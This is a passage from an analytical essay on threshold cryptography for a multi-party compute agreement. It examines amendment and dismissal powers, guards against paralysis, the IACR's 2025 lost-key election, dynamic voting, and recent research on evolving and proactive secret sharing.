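The power to amend the rule needs the same test. If any five holders may rewrite it, the effective rule is "the start rule or 5-of-7", and everyone except the lab can start compute again. If any four may rewrite it, F1 can delete the outside check. An agreement may also let some holders change the amendment procedure, so designers have to check every sequence of changes that a fail-prone set could make, where each change is valid under the rule in force at the time. The test should also include the firmware manufacturer, because it can change what the chips enforce.

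The power to dismiss keyholders can threaten availability. Suppose the two allies could dismiss the court's keyholder and leave the post empty. They could then block every run by refusing to sign. The start rule would lose availability against F3, the only fail-prone set that could not already block a run.

The effective rule is a worst case, because appointees do not always obey. A judge with a fixed term may rule against the government that appointed them, and the state might have to wait years for a vacancy. The worst case is most realistic when the appointing body can also dismiss the appointee, but a patient government can look for a candidate who already agrees with it. A clause requiring one ally to confirm the appointment would be safer, because the smallest coalitions it adds, such as {L1, S1, S2, A1}, do not fit inside any fail-prone set.

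### Guarding the power to amend

An amendment should need more support than a single run does, because its effects last. If {L1, S1, C} could amend the rule, those three could let L1 start every later run alone. Designers have three main ways to prevent this, but each can leave the parties unable to amend the rule at all.

| Guard | What it prevents | How it can cause paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger coalition, such as six of the seven | a small group changing the rule | any two holders can stop every amendment |
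| A delay, such as 90 days, with a second round of signatures | a change made during a brief intrusion or threat | nobody can replace a missing holder for 90 days |
| Consent of the outgoing holder | others installing a successor who will obey them | a dead holder cannot consent, and a corrupt one may refuse |

Requiring six of the seven holders to approve an amendment gives nobody new power to start compute, because any six holders can already start it. The same is true of any amendment rule if every coalition that can amend can already start compute.

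But the chips have to enforce the stronger requirement, and that requires the holders to sign separately. If they instead hold shares of one key, L1, S1 and C can rebuild it and give it to anyone, whatever the treaty says about amendments.

A delay helps only if holders must approve the change again at the end, since a chip's owner could block an objection. The second round of signatures also makes a mobile adversary's task harder, because the adversary must either control the necessary holders both times or steal keys that remain valid. But if licenses last a week and the missing holder's signature is essential, compute could stop for about three months.

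In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his key by mistake, so nobody could count the votes. That trustee was Moti Yung, co-author of the 1991 paper on mobile adversaries. The IACR held the election again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). The news site DIGIT reports that the association replaced the trustee and adopted a two-of-three rule.

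Changing the rule could not rescue the first election, because moving the old key to new trustees would have required the missing share. The association could ask its members to vote again, but a lab whose only copy of some model weights was encrypted under a lost key would have to repeat the training.

The agreement could let the remaining holders replace anyone who dies, resigns or refuses, but this has the same drawback as guaranteeing availability. If everyone outside a fail-prone set F can replace its members, they can choose successors who will sign, so P \ F is in effect authorized. To recover from a permanent refusal by F1, the agreement would have to let {A1, A2, C} appoint new holders for both the lab and the state. A clause limited to deaths would be safer, but whoever certifies deaths could create a vacancy by falsely certifying one.

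Desmedt and Jajodia mention another way to avoid paralysis, called dynamic voting, in which a group adjusts the required majority as members become unavailable. Suppose any four of the seven holders may act. If two fall silent, the other five can change the rule to three of five. If two more fall silent, the last three can change it to two of three. The system keeps working, but an attacker who cuts off four holders in two stages leaves any two of the remaining three in control of the compute.

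### Rules that grow over time

Recent research on *evolving secret sharing* considers groups that keep growing. New parties arrive one at a time, and the dealer must give each a share without changing old shares or knowing how many parties will come or what the later rules will be. *Beyond the Linear Barrier* (Francati, Giammusso and Venturi, 2026) gives schemes for threshold and weighted rules in which the threshold can change with each arrival. Share size grew in proportion to the parties' total weight in earlier schemes, but in these it grows only roughly as a power of the logarithm of that weight.

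These short shares rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a largely theoretical technique for hiding how a program works. The schemes also trade flexibility against security. One protects against an adversary who chooses its victims as it goes along, but each party's weight must stay fixed. Another lets the weights of old parties change but assumes that the adversary picks all its victims in advance, which is unrealistic for keys that must last for decades.

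Some growing rules require the dealer to update old shares. *Evolving secret sharing revisited* (Francati and Venturi, 2025) identifies a "rigidity" property that some families of rules must have to avoid such updates. *Taming Adaptive Security and New Access Structures in Evolving Secret Sharing* (Francati, Giammusso and Venturi, 2026) extends the method to a much wider range of rules and begins the study of adversaries who choose their victims during the attack.

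*Secret Sharing with Additive Access Structures from Correlated Random Variables* (Miller and Chou, 2026) studies a case closer to that of the seven holders. The participants are fixed from the start, and the dealer can authorize any further coalition by sending a public message. In the paper's example with four participants, the dealer authorizes {1, 2, 4} first and {2, 3} later. The dealer chooses a secret at each step, and no coalition loses its authorization.

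That last restriction makes most of this work a poor fit for a compute agreement. If seven founders shared a key under a four-of-seven rule and the group later grew to 13, any four founders could still recover the key, even if the treaty now required seven votes. The dealer must also remain available to admit new parties. The main benefit is not having to contact existing holders, which matters little when there are seven and they can all attend a meeting. If the holders sign separately, admitting an eighth means adding one public key to the chips and editing the formula.

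Refreshing and redistribution suit a small group better. *Communication-Efficient (Proactive) Secure Computation for Dynamic General Adversary Structures and Dynamic Groups* (Eldefrawy, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) combines refreshing with changes to both the membership and the adversary structure. Its protocols let the group add and drop members, and let members recover lost shares. An "administrative entity" specifies each change to the adversary structure. In a compute agreement, whoever filled that role could decide which collusions the system guarded against, so the designers would have to include that role when they worked out the effective rule.
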